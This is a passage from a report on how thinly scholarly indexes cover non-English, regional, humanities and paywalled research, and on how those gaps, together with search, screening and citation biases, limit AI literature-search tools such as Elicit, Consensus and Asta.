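Latin America built regional indexes long before OpenAlex existed. The two best known, SciELO (1998) and Redalyc (2003), publish open-access journals from the region, mostly in Spanish and Portuguese. Pradier and colleagues describe Latin America as the only region with a scholarly publishing system fairly independent of the English-language mainstream.

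*The multi-scale and multi-lingual circulation of knowledge*, a presentation on Latin American data sources, compares the number of articles in each language:

| Source | Articles in Spanish | Articles in Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| SciELO and Redalyc combined | 345,391 | 253,648 |
| Scopus | 373,419 | 120,613 |
| Web of Science | 270,632 | 131,204 |

Spanish accounts for 43.7% of the articles in SciELO and Redalyc, but only 1.5% of those in Scopus and 0.9% in Web of Science. The counts differ much less than the percentages, and Scopus has more articles in Spanish than the two regional indexes combined. But its total includes articles from journals in Spain, so it doesn't measure how much Latin American research Scopus contains. Scopus and Web of Science each have only about half as many articles in Portuguese as the regional indexes.

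Web of Science hosts some regional literature outside its main index. *Regional and Global Science* (Velez-Cuartas, Lucio-Arias and Leydesdorff, 2015) explains that the SciELO Citation Index joined the platform in 2014 as a collection separate from the Core Collection. A researcher whose university pays for the platform can still miss the SciELO journals by searching only the Core Collection.

OpenAlex handles Latin American work relatively well. More than 90% of its Spanish and Portuguese labels were correct even before the software changed. Céspedes and colleagues think this is partly because the region's open databases and repositories supply good records that anyone can collect. The contrast with China suggests that an inclusive index's coverage of a language depends heavily on whether local databases let outsiders copy their records.

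OpenAlex's advantage varies with the kind of research. Fuente-Gutiérrez and Kippes studied articles published between 2013 and 2023 with authors in both Argentina and Spain. OpenAlex had 27.9% more of these articles than Web of Science and 29.3% more than Scopus. These differences are much smaller than the fivefold one for open-access journals, probably because international teams often publish in journals that the selective indexes already include.

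Purely local research is more likely to be left out. According to *Beyond the oligopoly*, a study of journals in seven countries, universities and other educational institutions publish more than 75% of the journals in Colombia and Brazil. A dengue survey in a Colombian university's journal is therefore an ordinary example of what Scopus can miss.

### Does selection screen for quality or for language?

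Clarivate and Elsevier don't try to index everything. They argue that editorial review keeps out journals with weak standards. This screening is arguably more important for an AI tool than for an experienced human reader, since the tool may present a claim from a bad paper as confidently as one from a good paper.

OpenAlex contained more than a third of the predatory titles in Donner's test. Zhang and colleagues found two unrelated journals, with separate websites and different articles, that advertised the same ISSN. OpenAlex had merged them into one, though an editor who looked at both websites would probably notice that they were different journals. If one of them was an impostor using a legitimate journal's ISSN, its papers would appear in OpenAlex under the legitimate journal's name.

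Some admission rules, such as Scopus's requirement for English abstracts, test language more than quality. The citation criteria that Web of Science uses for its higher tier have a similar effect. Pradier and colleagues found that 98.9% of the references in their data pointed to works in English, though the real share is probably somewhat lower because reference records are less complete for other languages. By contrast, more than a quarter of the references in Indonesian articles were to other Indonesian publications. If most of the journals that cite an Indonesian journal are outside the index, those citations are unlikely to help it get in.

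The numbers for China are also hard to explain by quality alone. Zhang and colleagues cite a count of about 997,300 articles in Chinese-language science journals in 2023. Mongeon and colleagues found only 3,915 articles labelled as Chinese in Web of Science over three years. Their comparison undercounts because it required a matching DOI in OpenAlex and excluded the Emerging Sources Citation Index, but even ten times as many articles would be only about 1% of China's output in its own language. Some of the rest is no doubt poor, but Chinese universities and libraries maintain their own selective lists, and it would be surprising if almost nothing on them met an international standard.

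Coverage also depends on whether an index deliberately recruits journals from a region. Maddi and colleagues note that Australian journals benefited from a regional expansion of Web of Science between 2006 and 2008, which helps explain Oceania's exceptional coverage. Those journals may have been good enough to include years earlier.

Language can't be the whole explanation, though. Researchers in Kenya and Nigeria publish almost entirely in English, yet Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck cite a 2024 study that found that sub-Saharan Africa was the most under-represented region in both selective indexes. Possible causes include weaker editing, low citation counts, a lack of staff to prepare an application, and reviewers' prejudice about where good research comes from.

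To separate these explanations, experts would need to rate articles from included and excluded journals in the same field, translated where necessary, without knowing the source. The coverage studies by Maddi, Céspedes, Zhang and their colleagues don't include such ratings. I would be overreading their results if I treated every excluded journal as good, but assuming that excluded journals are bad would be a worse mistake. Inclusion in a selective index is reasonable evidence that a journal has working editorial standards, while exclusion is only weak evidence that it lacks them, especially if it doesn't publish in English.

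### Semantic Scholar and the enlarged OpenAlex

These comparisons test Web of Science, Scopus or OpenAlex, but none includes Semantic Scholar, which many tools depend on. Elicit and Consensus can fill some of its gaps from their other suppliers. Undermind and Asta appear to rely on Semantic Scholar alone, so the figures above give only a rough idea of what they might be missing.

Since Semantic Scholar is inclusive, it probably has more non-English work than Scopus, but it may have faced the same barriers in China as OpenAlex. Céspedes and colleagues cite a comparison of eight free databases in which OpenAlex had more complete and accurate records than Semantic Scholar. A tool that depends on abstracts could therefore miss some works that are in Semantic Scholar's index.

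The OpenAlex figures are also getting old, since they describe the index in 2023 and 2024. It has since grown to 477 million works, according to OpenAlex (2026), mainly through repository records added with the rewrite. These records may improve coverage of Latin American and African university archives, but will probably do much less for Chinese journals, whose DOIs come from China's own agencies.

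## Which disciplines, kinds of document and publishers do they cover thinly?

The selective indexes leave out far more of the social sciences and humanities than of physics or medicine. Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado sorted the journal articles, reviews and letters from 2015 to 2024 in Web of Science, Scopus and OpenAlex into the same five fields. They also matched records by DOI to see how many of OpenAlex's papers the selective indexes included.

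| Field | Share of Web of Science | Share of Scopus | Share of OpenAlex | OpenAlex papers also in Web of Science | OpenAlex papers also in Scopus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 9.0% | 12.1% | 20.4% | 30% | 35% |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 43.3% | 37.3% | 34.5% | 65% | 71% |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 23.1% | 22.5% | 17.8% | 78% | 81% |
| Life and earth sciences | 14.8% | 17.7% | 15.4% | 67% | 73% |
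| Mathematics and computer science | 9.8% | 10.4% | 11.9% | 61% | 67% |

OpenAlex has 7.4 million papers in the social sciences and humanities, compared with 3.2 million in Scopus and 2.1 million in Web of Science. It includes most of the papers in the other two, and 93% of those in Web of Science. A tool that can cite only Web of Science is therefore at a much bigger disadvantage on questions about schools or medieval trade than on questions about semiconductors.

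The comparison has two weaknesses. The classification software couldn't assign a field to a third of OpenAlex's papers, about 18 million, and nobody knows how many of those belong to the humanities. OpenAlex also labels some editorials and other minor items as articles, so part of what the selective indexes lack is material that few people would cite. But OpenAlex mislabels items in other fields too, so the mislabeling probably doesn't explain why the overlap is 30% in one field and 78% in another.

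Language explains part of the difference. OpenAlex labels about 29% of its papers in the social sciences and humanities as non-English, compared with 3% in the physical sciences and engineering. But it also has more social sciences and humanities papers labelled as English than Web of Science does, 5.2 million compared with 1.9 million. That gap makes up over 60% of the difference between the two indexes. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because the data come from August 2025, before OpenAlex replaced its language-detection software.

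OpenAlex has far fewer items than Scopus from some famous journals. For *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications*, Lovakov and Sterligov (2026) counted the items from 2020 to 2025 in 2,032 journals that Norwegian experts rank in their top tier. OpenAlex had more items than Scopus for 81% of them, but it had only six from the Harvard Law Review, against 334 in Scopus. It had five from The Burlington Magazine, an art history journal, against 376 in Scopus, and 11 from a leading German journal on papyri and inscriptions, against 944.

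OpenAlex also has thin coverage of some journals outside law and the humanities. For example, it has 91 items from the Journal of Machine Learning Research, while Scopus has 2,022. Lovakov and Sterligov attribute some discrepancies to errors in OpenAlex, such as a wrong year or journal, so it may list some of these articles under another journal's name. Missing DOIs are another likely cause, because OpenAlex depends heavily on Crossref.

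Raw counts can also make OpenAlex look better than it is. It has 48,362 items from the journal Cancer Research, while Scopus has 2,562. For medical journals like this one, much of the surplus is short conference abstracts.

### Books, theses and reports

These figures cover only journals, so they probably make the humanities look better covered than they are. A historian's main work is often a book, a lawyer may rely on a treatise, and a health ministry publishes its findings in a report. Scopus and Web of Science mainly index journals, and their editors can't add a report that belongs to no journal. An inclusive index could add one only if a registry, repository or web page supplies a record, and many reports have no DOI or abstract.

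National journals are at a related disadvantage when indexes use citation counts to decide which journals to admit. A study of Colombian land law interests mostly Colombian lawyers, so it makes sense to publish it in Spanish, and few researchers elsewhere will cite it. A physicist in Bogotá, by contrast, writes for the same readers as one in Berlin, and both usually publish in English. OpenAlex's coverage of core Chinese journals, which ranges from 64% in medicine to 8% in literature, fits this explanation.

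Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado report 3.56 million book items in Scopus, about 3.5% of the index, from 399,000 stand-alone titles and 1,283 series. Scopus also has 12.9 million conference papers. It therefore covers conference papers, a major alternative to the journal article in computer science and engineering, more heavily than books, which are the alternative in the humanities.

A coverage rate for reports or theses would need a complete list of them, and none exists. Reference lists offer a rough substitute, because authors cite the works they used whether or not an index has them. Culbert and colleagues examined the references of the 16.8 million papers from 2015 to 2022 that appear in all three indexes. Their totals, which Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado reproduce, work out as follows:

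| Index | References counted per paper | References to works in the index | Share in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | 43.2 | 33.4 | 77% |
| Scopus | 43.3 | 33.4 | 77% |
| OpenAlex | 34.9 | 34.9 | not known, because it drops the rest |

Nearly a quarter of the references in these papers are to works that Web of Science and Scopus don't contain or couldn't match. They include references to theses, editorials and grey literature (reports issued outside academic publishing), and garbled references to works the indexes do have. The data don't include a separate rate for each type of document.

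OpenAlex's figure is surprisingly low, given that it has over three times as many records as either of the others. It covers only one or two more of the works that a typical paper in this group cites. If the true number of references is about 43, OpenAlex has around 81% of them. The extra records therefore add little for mainstream papers. The result would probably be different for a history article, since papers that appear in all three indexes come mostly from science and medicine and cite mostly other journal articles.

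The missing references also affect tools that follow citations. Suppose an indexed article on dengue cites a report by Colombia's health ministry that OpenAlex doesn't have. OpenAlex drops the reference, so a tool that follows the article's references there can't find the report. Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado also describe a separate test on 259 articles, in which OpenAlex recorded about a quarter fewer references than the articles contained.

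Even when an index has books and theses, a tool may not use them, as Elicit's exclusion of both shows.

### Papers that a tool can find but not read

A tool may have a paper's full text, only its abstract, or only its title. Publishers' paywalls are the main reason it lacks the full text. Tay explains that Consensus has full text for open-access papers and for a small number that publishers supply under agreements. For most other papers, Consensus, Elicit and Undermind work from the title and abstract.

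Paywalls add to the disadvantage of the humanities. They are more common there and in many social sciences than in computer science, high-energy physics and genomics, where many papers are open access and a tool can read much of the literature in full.

A university subscription usually doesn't give these tools access to the full text of paywalled papers. Consensus can link a reader to a paper through the reader's library, but its software can't follow that link. Elicit is the only tool Tay knows of that uses a library's subscriptions directly, which it does through a browser extension. In its longer reports, Consensus marks each citation with an icon that shows whether it used the full text or only the abstract.

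### Abstracts that publishers withhold

Tools could once rely on open indexes for most abstracts. *More open abstracts?* (Kramer, 2024) found that in October 2024 OpenAlex had abstracts for 83% of journal articles with a Crossref DOI published in the previous three years. Crossref had them for only 52%, because several large publishers don't deposit abstracts there. OpenAlex had collected the others from sources such as PubMed and publishers' websites.

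OpenAlex has taken down abstracts from two of the largest publishers. It removed those of Springer Nature's paywalled articles in November 2022 and those of Elsevier's in November 2024. Kramer estimated that the Elsevier takedown would remove 1.1 million abstracts of recent articles, and up to 11.5 million in all. Before the takedown, OpenAlex had abstracts for 82% of Elsevier's articles from 2022 to 2024. By September 2025 the share had fallen to 22.5%, according to Library Learning Space (2025), which summarises a post by Tay.

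The publishers have a commercial reason to do this. Most AI search tools rely on abstracts, and Elsevier sells one itself. Kramer notes that Elsevier had also sold another developer the right to use and display abstracts from its journals.

Figures from September 2026 show the effect on engineering. For *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, Cokyasar (2026) needed abstracts for 1.84 million English-language articles published since 2015 in 256 prominent engineering journals. Cokyasar took abstracts from OpenAlex, filled gaps from Semantic Scholar, and counted those with at least 40 words as usable.

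| Publisher | With a usable abstract | Articles (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Society of Chemistry | 3.2% | 32 |
| Springer | 21.6% | 64 |
| Elsevier | 35.9% | 750 |
| IEEE | 97.6% | 265 |
| Taylor & Francis | 98.9% | 29 |
| Wiley | 98.9% | 122 |
| MDPI | 99.3% | 333 |
| American Chemical Society | 99.7% | 131 |
| Other publishers | 85.8% | 113 |
| All articles | 68.0% | 1,840 |

Elsevier, Springer and the Royal Society of Chemistry published 46% of the articles but accounted for about 95% of the missing abstracts. Semantic Scholar helped somewhat; without it, the overall share would have been about 58%.

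Letting others collect abstracts seems to matter more for a publisher's coverage than depositing them in Crossref. Elsevier, Taylor & Francis, IEEE and the American Chemical Society deposited none in 2023 and 2024, according to *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the index. Yet the last three have abstracts for more than 97% of their articles in Cokyasar's data, presumably because OpenAlex can get them elsewhere.

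OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar have abstracts for most biomedical papers. *Invisible to humans, visible to machines* (2026) checked 4,000 of these papers and found abstracts for 99.4% of them in OpenAlex and 98.3% in Semantic Scholar. The sample included 360 Elsevier papers, none of which had an abstract in Crossref. OpenAlex lacked only 23 abstracts in the whole sample, so it had abstracts for at least 337 of the Elsevier papers.

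PubMed is the most likely explanation for the difference between medicine and engineering, because it collects abstracts from across biomedicine and engineering has no equivalent. The sample may also have contributed, since more than a third of the papers came from five publishers that deposit all their abstracts, some of which publish only open-access journals. The dengue researcher may therefore find few abstracts of medical papers missing, but a colleague who studies the engineering of water tanks could find a third missing.

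In 2025, 107.3 million OpenAlex records, or 40%, had no abstract (*OpenAlex*). Publishers withheld only some of the missing abstracts. Editorials and book reviews are often published without one, and Kramer suggests that this may explain the low figures for humanities publishers such as Brill. A search tool will have difficulty finding an article without an abstract, whether it is a philosophy article that never had one or a chemistry article whose abstract the publisher withdrew.

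Some systems discard papers without abstracts. In one Consensus search that Tay describes, the tool found 1,047 papers and immediately removed 333 that were duplicates or had no abstract. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (2025) presents a system that links scientific papers to technology, but it had to leave out every work without an English abstract. Those works made up 45.5% of OpenAlex in May 2024, before the Elsevier takedown.

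In a discussion of Kramer's (2024) *Blogpost comparing abstract coverage in Crossref and OpenAlex*, Tay mentioned that Elicit and Undermind had begun to show notices that they couldn't display certain abstracts because the content owner had asked them not to. Such a notice appears only once the tool has found the paper, and it doesn't indicate whether the tool can still search the abstract.

### A finding that isn't in the abstract

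Even a complete set of abstracts would leave out many results. Suppose a paywalled paper reports a trial of tank covers in 400 homes (the trial is fictional). The abstract gives the main result, which is that covers reduced mosquito larvae by 40%. A table in the results section splits the homes into two equal groups that started with the same number of larvae:

| Water supply | Homes | Reduction in larvae |
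|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 200 | 70% |
| A few days a week | 200 | 10% |
| All homes | 400 | 40% |

According to the paper, people with an intermittent water supply kept taking the covers off their tanks to refill them. The abstract doesn't mention the water supply.

The researcher asks whether tank covers work in places where water comes only a few days a week. A tool with the full text could find the table and answer that they barely do. A tool with only the abstract would compare her question with text that doesn't mention intermittent supply, so it might rank the paper too low to use. If it did use the paper, the language model would have only the 40% figure and could easily generate the answer that covers work well.

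If the publisher had also withheld the abstract, the tool would have only a title such as "A trial of container covers in three districts", and might discard the paper.

Abstracts often miss important features of the research and can misstate its findings, according to a study by Li and colleagues cited in Webster's *Scholarly AI Search Shortcomings and the Need for Better Metadata* (2026). Webster also cites work by Lin on MEDLINE articles, in which searching paragraphs of the full text consistently worked better than searching abstracts alone. Neither result shows how often full text would change an AI tool's answer, which would depend on the question. An abstract usually gives a trial's main result, but it often leaves out subgroups, side effects or details of the method.

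### Papers without an institution

Lovakov and Sterligov also compared OpenAlex and Scopus by publisher. They chose 639 journals for which the two indexes had nearly the same number of items, and counted links between those journals' papers and 200 German institutions. Their results therefore compare links and should not be read as a list of missing papers. A paper with authors in Bonn and Leipzig counts as two links.

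OpenAlex had 6.8% fewer links than Scopus overall, and fewer for 19 of 23 publishers. The shortfall was largest for two scientific societies, Optica (26.8%) and the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (26.0%). It was 17.5% for Wolters Kluwer Health, 9.2% for Elsevier, 6.9% for Wiley and 5.8% for Springer Nature. The American Chemical Society had almost the same number of links in both indexes.

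Nearly all the papers are in OpenAlex. Lovakov and Sterligov examined 4,645 links that only Scopus had, and found an OpenAlex record for the paper in all but four cases. In 34% of cases, OpenAlex seemed to lack that author's link to the institution, and in 23% it had no affiliations for any author. Some of the other cases were disagreements about, for example, whether a research centre belongs to a university.

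Missing institutions affect searches limited by country, though they shouldn't affect searches by topic. OpenAlex works out a paper's country from its authors' institutions, so a search limited to German research would miss a German paper with no institution on record. Consensus has a country filter, and if that filter relies on OpenAlex's affiliations, it will have the same gaps. In 19 of the 639 journals, more than half of the papers in an average year had no institution listed, and nearly all of those journals are in the social sciences and humanities.

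The data are from October 2026, just after OpenAlex had substantially improved its matching of papers to institutions. Lovakov and Sterligov suspect that their results are better than average, because they studied leading journals and institutions in a rich country.

### What library and publisher assistants leave out

A provider can also keep its content out of an AI assistant while leaving it in the index that the assistant searches. Primo Research Assistant, which many universities offer in their library catalogues, is the clearest case. Ex Libris' *Getting Started with Primo Research Assistant* lists five providers whose collections the tool doesn't use: Elsevier, JSTOR, the American Psychological Association (APA), DataCite and the magazine publisher Condé Nast. The tool also excludes copies of their content that reach the index through other companies' databases.

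The assistant also leaves out news, most subscription databases of abstracts, retracted papers, and sources whose records have too little information. CARLI's *Primo VE Research Assistant*, a webinar summary from a consortium of Illinois libraries, reports that the tool also doesn't return a library's local collections, and that it misses content from the large database company EBSCO unless another provider supplies the same record.

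The list of providers may not be up to date. CARLI (2024) quoted the same five in October 2024, but Pruka (2025) listed only four on a library help page in September 2025, leaving out the APA. Ex Libris's page has no date, and the company says the list may change while providers discuss AI tools with the groups they answer to.

These exclusions affect some fields much more than others. JSTOR is best known for its archive of humanities and social science journals, the APA publishes many of the main journals in psychology, and DataCite registers theses, reports and datasets in repositories. A psychology student could therefore get an answer from the assistant based on five abstracts, none of them from an APA or Elsevier journal, even though the university subscribes to both. The assistant's "View more results" button runs an ordinary Primo search, which may find the missing papers, but the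 written answer won't change.

Webster reports that the assistants in Scopus and Web of Science, which search their own companies' indexes, also rely mainly on titles and abstracts, with some added subject terms. Buying one therefore doesn't give a university an assistant that searches the full text of the papers it subscribes to. But Culbert and colleagues found that Scopus and Web of Science each had abstracts for more than 92% of the shared papers, while OpenAlex had them for 87%. The gap has probably widened, because OpenAlex had only 243 million records at the time of that study, which suggests the data predate the Elsevier takedown.

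The better choice therefore depends on the field. An engineer may well be better off with Scopus AI, because Scopus has four-fifths of OpenAlex's papers in the physical sciences and engineering and is much more likely to have abstracts for Elsevier papers. A historian would gain less from those abstracts and would lose access to many more journals.

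## How much of what a tool misses is the fault of its index?

In the most detailed test so far, the index caused only a small share of the misses. Elicit missed 125 of the 195 studies behind four published health reviews, but only 15 of the 125 were missing from Semantic Scholar, the index it searched. Elicit's search failed to find most of the others, and its screening step rejected the rest. Indexes cover this kind of literature unusually well, though, so they probably cause a much larger share of the misses elsewhere.

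### Three places to lose a paper

A relevant paper reaches the user only if the index contains it, the search retrieves it, and the screening step (where software or a person judges each result against the question) keeps it. Recall is therefore the product of three rates:

recall = share of relevant works in the index × share of those retrieved × share of those kept

*Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) gives enough detail to calculate all three. Lau and Golder chose four reviews based on searches of conventional databases. The topics were the harms of vaping for young people, the cost-effectiveness of programmes to increase physical activity in the UK, fertility treatment with drugs that widen blood vessels, and breast reconstruction after mastectomy. In February and March 2025, they put each review's question to the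 paid version of Elicit. Elicit picked the 500 papers it ranked most relevant and scored each against inclusion criteria, which Lau and Golder had adjusted to match the original review. They also checked whether Semantic Scholar had a record of each study that Elicit didn't find.

| Review | Studies included | In Semantic Scholar | Retrieved by Elicit | Kept by Elicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaping | 56 | 51 (91%) | 25 (49%) | 14 (56%) |
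| Physical activity | 50 | 45 (90%) | 23 (51%) | 12 (52%) |
| Fertility treatment | 48 | 43 (90%) | 36 (84%) | 32 (89%) |
| Breast reconstruction | 41 | 41 (100%) | 20 (49%) | 12 (60%) |
| All four | 195 | 180 (92%) | 104 (58%) | 70 (67%) |

Each percentage is a share of the number to its left. Lau and Golder reported the four cases separately; this report added the pooling and the three-way split.

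Semantic Scholar contained 92% of the studies, Elicit retrieved 58% of those, and 67% of the retrieved studies passed its screening, so the pooled recall was 36% (0.92 × 0.58 × 0.67). Of the 125 studies Elicit missed, 15 (12%) were not in Semantic Scholar, 76 (61%) were there but Elicit didn't retrieve them, and 34 (27%) were among its 500 results but failed its screening. If nothing else had changed, a complete index would have raised recall to only 39%, perfect screening to 53%, and a perfect search to 62%.

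The index may account for somewhat more than 12% of the missed studies. Lau and Golder looked the studies up in Semantic Scholar itself, which held over 200 million papers, but Elicit was searching only 126 million at the time. Some of the 76 may therefore have been missing from Elicit's own collection. Others may have had no abstract for Elicit to search, since 25 of them were not open access and publishers withhold many abstracts of paywalled papers. But missing abstracts from paywalled papers can't explain the misses in the physical activity review, where all 22 of the indexed studies that Elicit failed to retrieve were open access.

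The limit of 500 papers probably cost Elicit some studies too. The authors of the breast reconstruction review had screened 6,308 records, and those of the physical activity review 4,868. But the vaping reviewers had screened only 381, and Elicit still missed half of the studies that Semantic Scholar had. (The vaping reviewers had an easier job, because they mainly used a database that contains only systematic reviews.)

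Some of Elicit's screening decisions look arbitrary. It rejected a breast reconstruction study that met every criterion and scored 4.8, because the cut-off was "greater than 4.8", yet it accepted several other studies with the same score. In the physical activity case, it listed one paper twice, rejecting the copy it scored 4.1 and keeping the one it scored 4.8. It also kept nine papers published before 2015, despite an explicit instruction to exclude them. Elicit shows its reasons for all 500 papers, so a careful user could correct these mistakes, but the user can't do this for a paper that Elicit never retrieved.

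### Better searches of the same index

Other tests also show how much depends on the search. In *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search*, Elicit found 26 of the 106 studies behind four glaucoma reviews, ranging from 15 of 30 for one review to 2 of 32 for another. For the first of these, the researchers also tried a query with the operators AND and OR, as they might in PubMed, and Elicit found none of the 30. The index was the same, so the difference came from the wording of the query.

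Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, tried to recover the works cited by 250 computer science papers, using arXiv, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. Keyword searches alone found about 15% of the cited works, even when they returned 100,000 results. When the system also followed references from the papers it had found, its first 10,000 results contained more than 80%. The sources evidently contained most of the works that the keyword searches missed.

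This improvement is larger than a typical user could expect. The system read the full text of each of the 250 papers, including the passages that discuss the cited works, while a user usually has only a question. One sentence in the study suggests that the system followed the papers' own reference lists, which would have given it the answers, but according to the detailed description it started from search results. Good coverage was also almost guaranteed, because the test included only cited works that were on arXiv. Few users would read 10,000 results, and the first 100 results from the best version of the system included only 22% of the cited works. The figure for ScholarQA, the Ai2 tool that became Asta's report writer, was 13.5%, though it started from the abstract alone.

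Reference lists are also an imperfect benchmark. A language model rated only 51% of the cited works as at least moderately relevant to the papers that cited them. Many of the others were standard methods or software, which a search on the topic is unlikely to return.

A short list of results also limits recall. In the cardiology test by Di Febo and colleagues, 26 of the 59 studies in the published reviews appeared in none of the five tools' lists. PubMed was one of the five and probably indexes most of those 26 studies, but each list stopped at ten papers.

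Elicit has changed since Lau and Golder tested it. It now screens up to 40,000 papers and advertises 95% recall, along with 97% sensitivity when it screens abstracts. If those rates held for the four health reviews and index coverage stayed at 92%, overall recall would be 0.92 × 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.85. Studies missing from the index would then make up about half of the losses, up from 12%, because better search and screening would miss fewer of the studies the index contains.

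These are the company's own figures, and independent evidence is older. *Evaluating automated or artificial intelligence search tools for evidence synthesis* (Featherstone, 2026) describes a comparison of three leading tools at Canada's Drug Agency in autumn 2024. Their performance varied so much between tasks that the agency decided to use them only for particular tasks and types of project.

### Papers that the reviewers missed

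Like the high coverage figures for clinical guidelines, the 92% applies only to studies that reviewers had already found. Here, they found them mostly through databases such as MEDLINE and Embase, and mostly in English-language medicine. A study missing from every database would probably not be among the 195. Elicit also found three more vaping reviews, but the test excluded them because they weren't available in English.

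The reviewers' searches also missed studies. Lau and Golder sent the original reviewers the additional studies that Elicit found, and 11 met the reviews' criteria. Four were fertility trials that weren't in MEDLINE or Embase. Of the two on vaping, one was a report and the other was in none of the databases the reviewers had searched. One study for the physical activity review was in PsycINFO, a psychology database, but the reviewers' filter for economic research removed it. Lau and Golder don't explain why the reviewers missed the other four, all on breast reconstruction.

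Elicit therefore seems to have benefited from searching an inclusive index in at least six of the 11 cases. It kept 36% of the studies the reviewers knew about. If it kept the same share of the eligible studies they missed, they missed about 31, including the 11 it found. The true number is probably higher, because a study missing from MEDLINE is also more likely to be missing from Semantic Scholar or to have a poor record there.

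Suppose an index contains 30% of the relevant works on a topic, and the tool retrieves 58% of those and keeps 67% of what it retrieves, as Elicit did. Recall is then 0.30 × 0.58 × 0.67, or about 12%. Out of every 100 relevant works, the tool would miss about 88, including 70 that aren't in the index.

Coverage of 30% is low but realistic, since OpenAlex included an even smaller share of the articles in China's core journals. Recall on a topic that depends on those journals would probably be below 12%.

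### Do tools favour highly cited papers?

A tool can neglect some kinds of work even when its index covers them well, because it shows or cites only a small part of what it retrieves. In one Consensus search that Tay describes, 573 papers passed the initial filters, and the tool's ranking eliminated all but the 50 it used.

Consensus openly favours prominent work. It first selects about 1,500 papers whose text matches the question, then reorders them by relevance and "research strength", which includes citation counts, recency and the journal's reputation. Its optional medical mode covers only clinical guidelines and the 1,000 medical journals that Consensus ranks highest, so it probably excludes a small Colombian university's journal.

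Consensus and Elicit returned highly cited papers in the cardiology test, which fits this description. This doesn't prove that their rankings are biased, because important trials attract many citations and an expert might put the same trials first. To show bias, a test would have to compare equally relevant papers with different citation counts.

An audit of Asta gives a more mixed picture. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, put ten questions about the study of science to Asta in late October 2025 and repeated them four days later. In the first round, 56 of the 262 references had more than 100 citations, but 28 had none. The median for a question ranged from 4 to 62, far below the medians of several hundred that Naser found for unaided models in other fields. (The audit lists the same ten medians for the second round,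 although Asta cited different papers, so one set is probably a mistake.)

The audit didn't compare these references with the other relevant papers in Semantic Scholar, so it can't show whether Asta cites famous papers more often than it should. Semantic Scholar's search does favour recent papers with many citations, and Asta inherits that bias.

Asta has a clearer bias towards papers that it can read in full. For each question, it collects up to 256 passages from open-access papers but no more than 20 abstracts. In the audit, it typically retrieved about 250 passages and between 0 and 19 abstracts. A paywalled paper can therefore be in the index and match the question well but still have little chance of appearing in the answer. This bias could help the Colombian dengue survey if the journal is open access and Semantic Scholar has the full text.

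Chance also affects which papers Asta cites. Asked twice whether open access increases citations, it cited 38 papers the first time and only 13 of those the second time. For another question, it repeated 21 of the 22 papers from its first answer. A paper's absence from one answer is therefore weak evidence that the index lacks it or that the ranking is biased against it.

### Choosing among papers of equal standing

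Language models have their own biases in what they cite. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested for these biases without a search step and with the usual signs of status removed. Each prompt gave a model 30 papers, drawn at random from 120 real ones on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small AI model to imitate a larger one. The model had to write a short review or opinion piece citing at most ten of them. The titles and abstracts were real, but the authors' names were false, the years were random, and the journals and citation counts were hidden.

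All 11 models repeatedly cited the same papers. The 12 most-cited papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of each model's citations. If the models had picked at random, the top 12 would have received 15.6%, which is more than a tenth because some papers would be picked more often than others by chance. Each model left between 2 and 20 of the papers uncited, although each paper appeared in about 30 prompts.

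Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly favoured the same papers, so using several of them together wouldn't help much. Even the best combination left more than half of the excess concentration. But in early trials with no limit on citations, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable preference. A tool that cites more papers may therefore favour particular papers less.

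Eight experts completed 53 of the same prompts, and their choices were about as spread out as random ones, which is some evidence that the models weren't simply identifying the best papers. It is weak evidence about experts in general, though, because one person did 41 of the 53. The models may have recognised well-known titles from their training data. Either way, the index can't explain the pattern, because every paper had the same chance of being shown.

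### Do tools favour English?

A keyword search in English will miss most papers whose records are only in French, even if the index has all of them. Valentini, Kozlowski and Larivière (2025) measured this in *CLIRudit* with 16,389 articles from Érudit, a Canadian platform for the humanities and social sciences. They searched the French titles and abstracts with sets of three English keywords that the articles' authors had given them.

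| Search method | Share of relevant articles in the first 100 results |
|---|---|
| Keyword search, no translation | 42% |
| Keyword search in French, after a model translated the query | 71% |
| Keyword search in English, after a model translated the articles | 83% |
| Best vector search, no translation | 90% |

The best vector search did as well on the French text as on the authors' own English translations. Translating the articles worked better than translating the query because a few keywords give a translation model little context. For example, the model translated the sociologist Beck's surname as the French word for "call".

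So a well-designed tool can overcome most of the language barrier, at least for French. Real searches are harder, because this collection had no English articles on the same topics that could take up the first 100 places. Tools may also do worse in other languages. *KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that matches online claims to scientific papers. The system worked better in English and French than in German, though extra German training examples improved the German results considerably.

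When a tool ranks articles in several languages, it seems to favour those in English and in the language of the question. *All Languages Matter* (2026) found that about 60% of the documents one widely used ranking model chose were in one of those two languages.

Search models may seem to prefer English partly because more of the answers are in English. In *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used questions whose answers were mostly in the English Wikipedia. After they adjusted for this, the preference for English shrank, and they concluded that search models mainly favour documents in the language of the question.

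Their own results support that conclusion for only four of the eight languages they tested: English, Chinese, Japanese and Portuguese. For questions in Spanish, English documents still scored higher than Spanish ones, though the gap fell from 6.1 points to 2.5. The Colombian researcher might find more local studies by asking in Spanish, but she would still be at some disadvantage.

A model may not cite a paper in another language even when the tool retrieves it. In *Linguistic Nepotism* (Ki, Carpuat and colleagues, 2025), six open models received an English question, several documents and a sentence from an answer, and had to cite the document that supported the sentence. The researchers then translated only that document and retested the models. On average, accuracy fell by 8 percentage points when the document was in Spanish, 9 in French, 18 in Bengali and 24 in Swahili.

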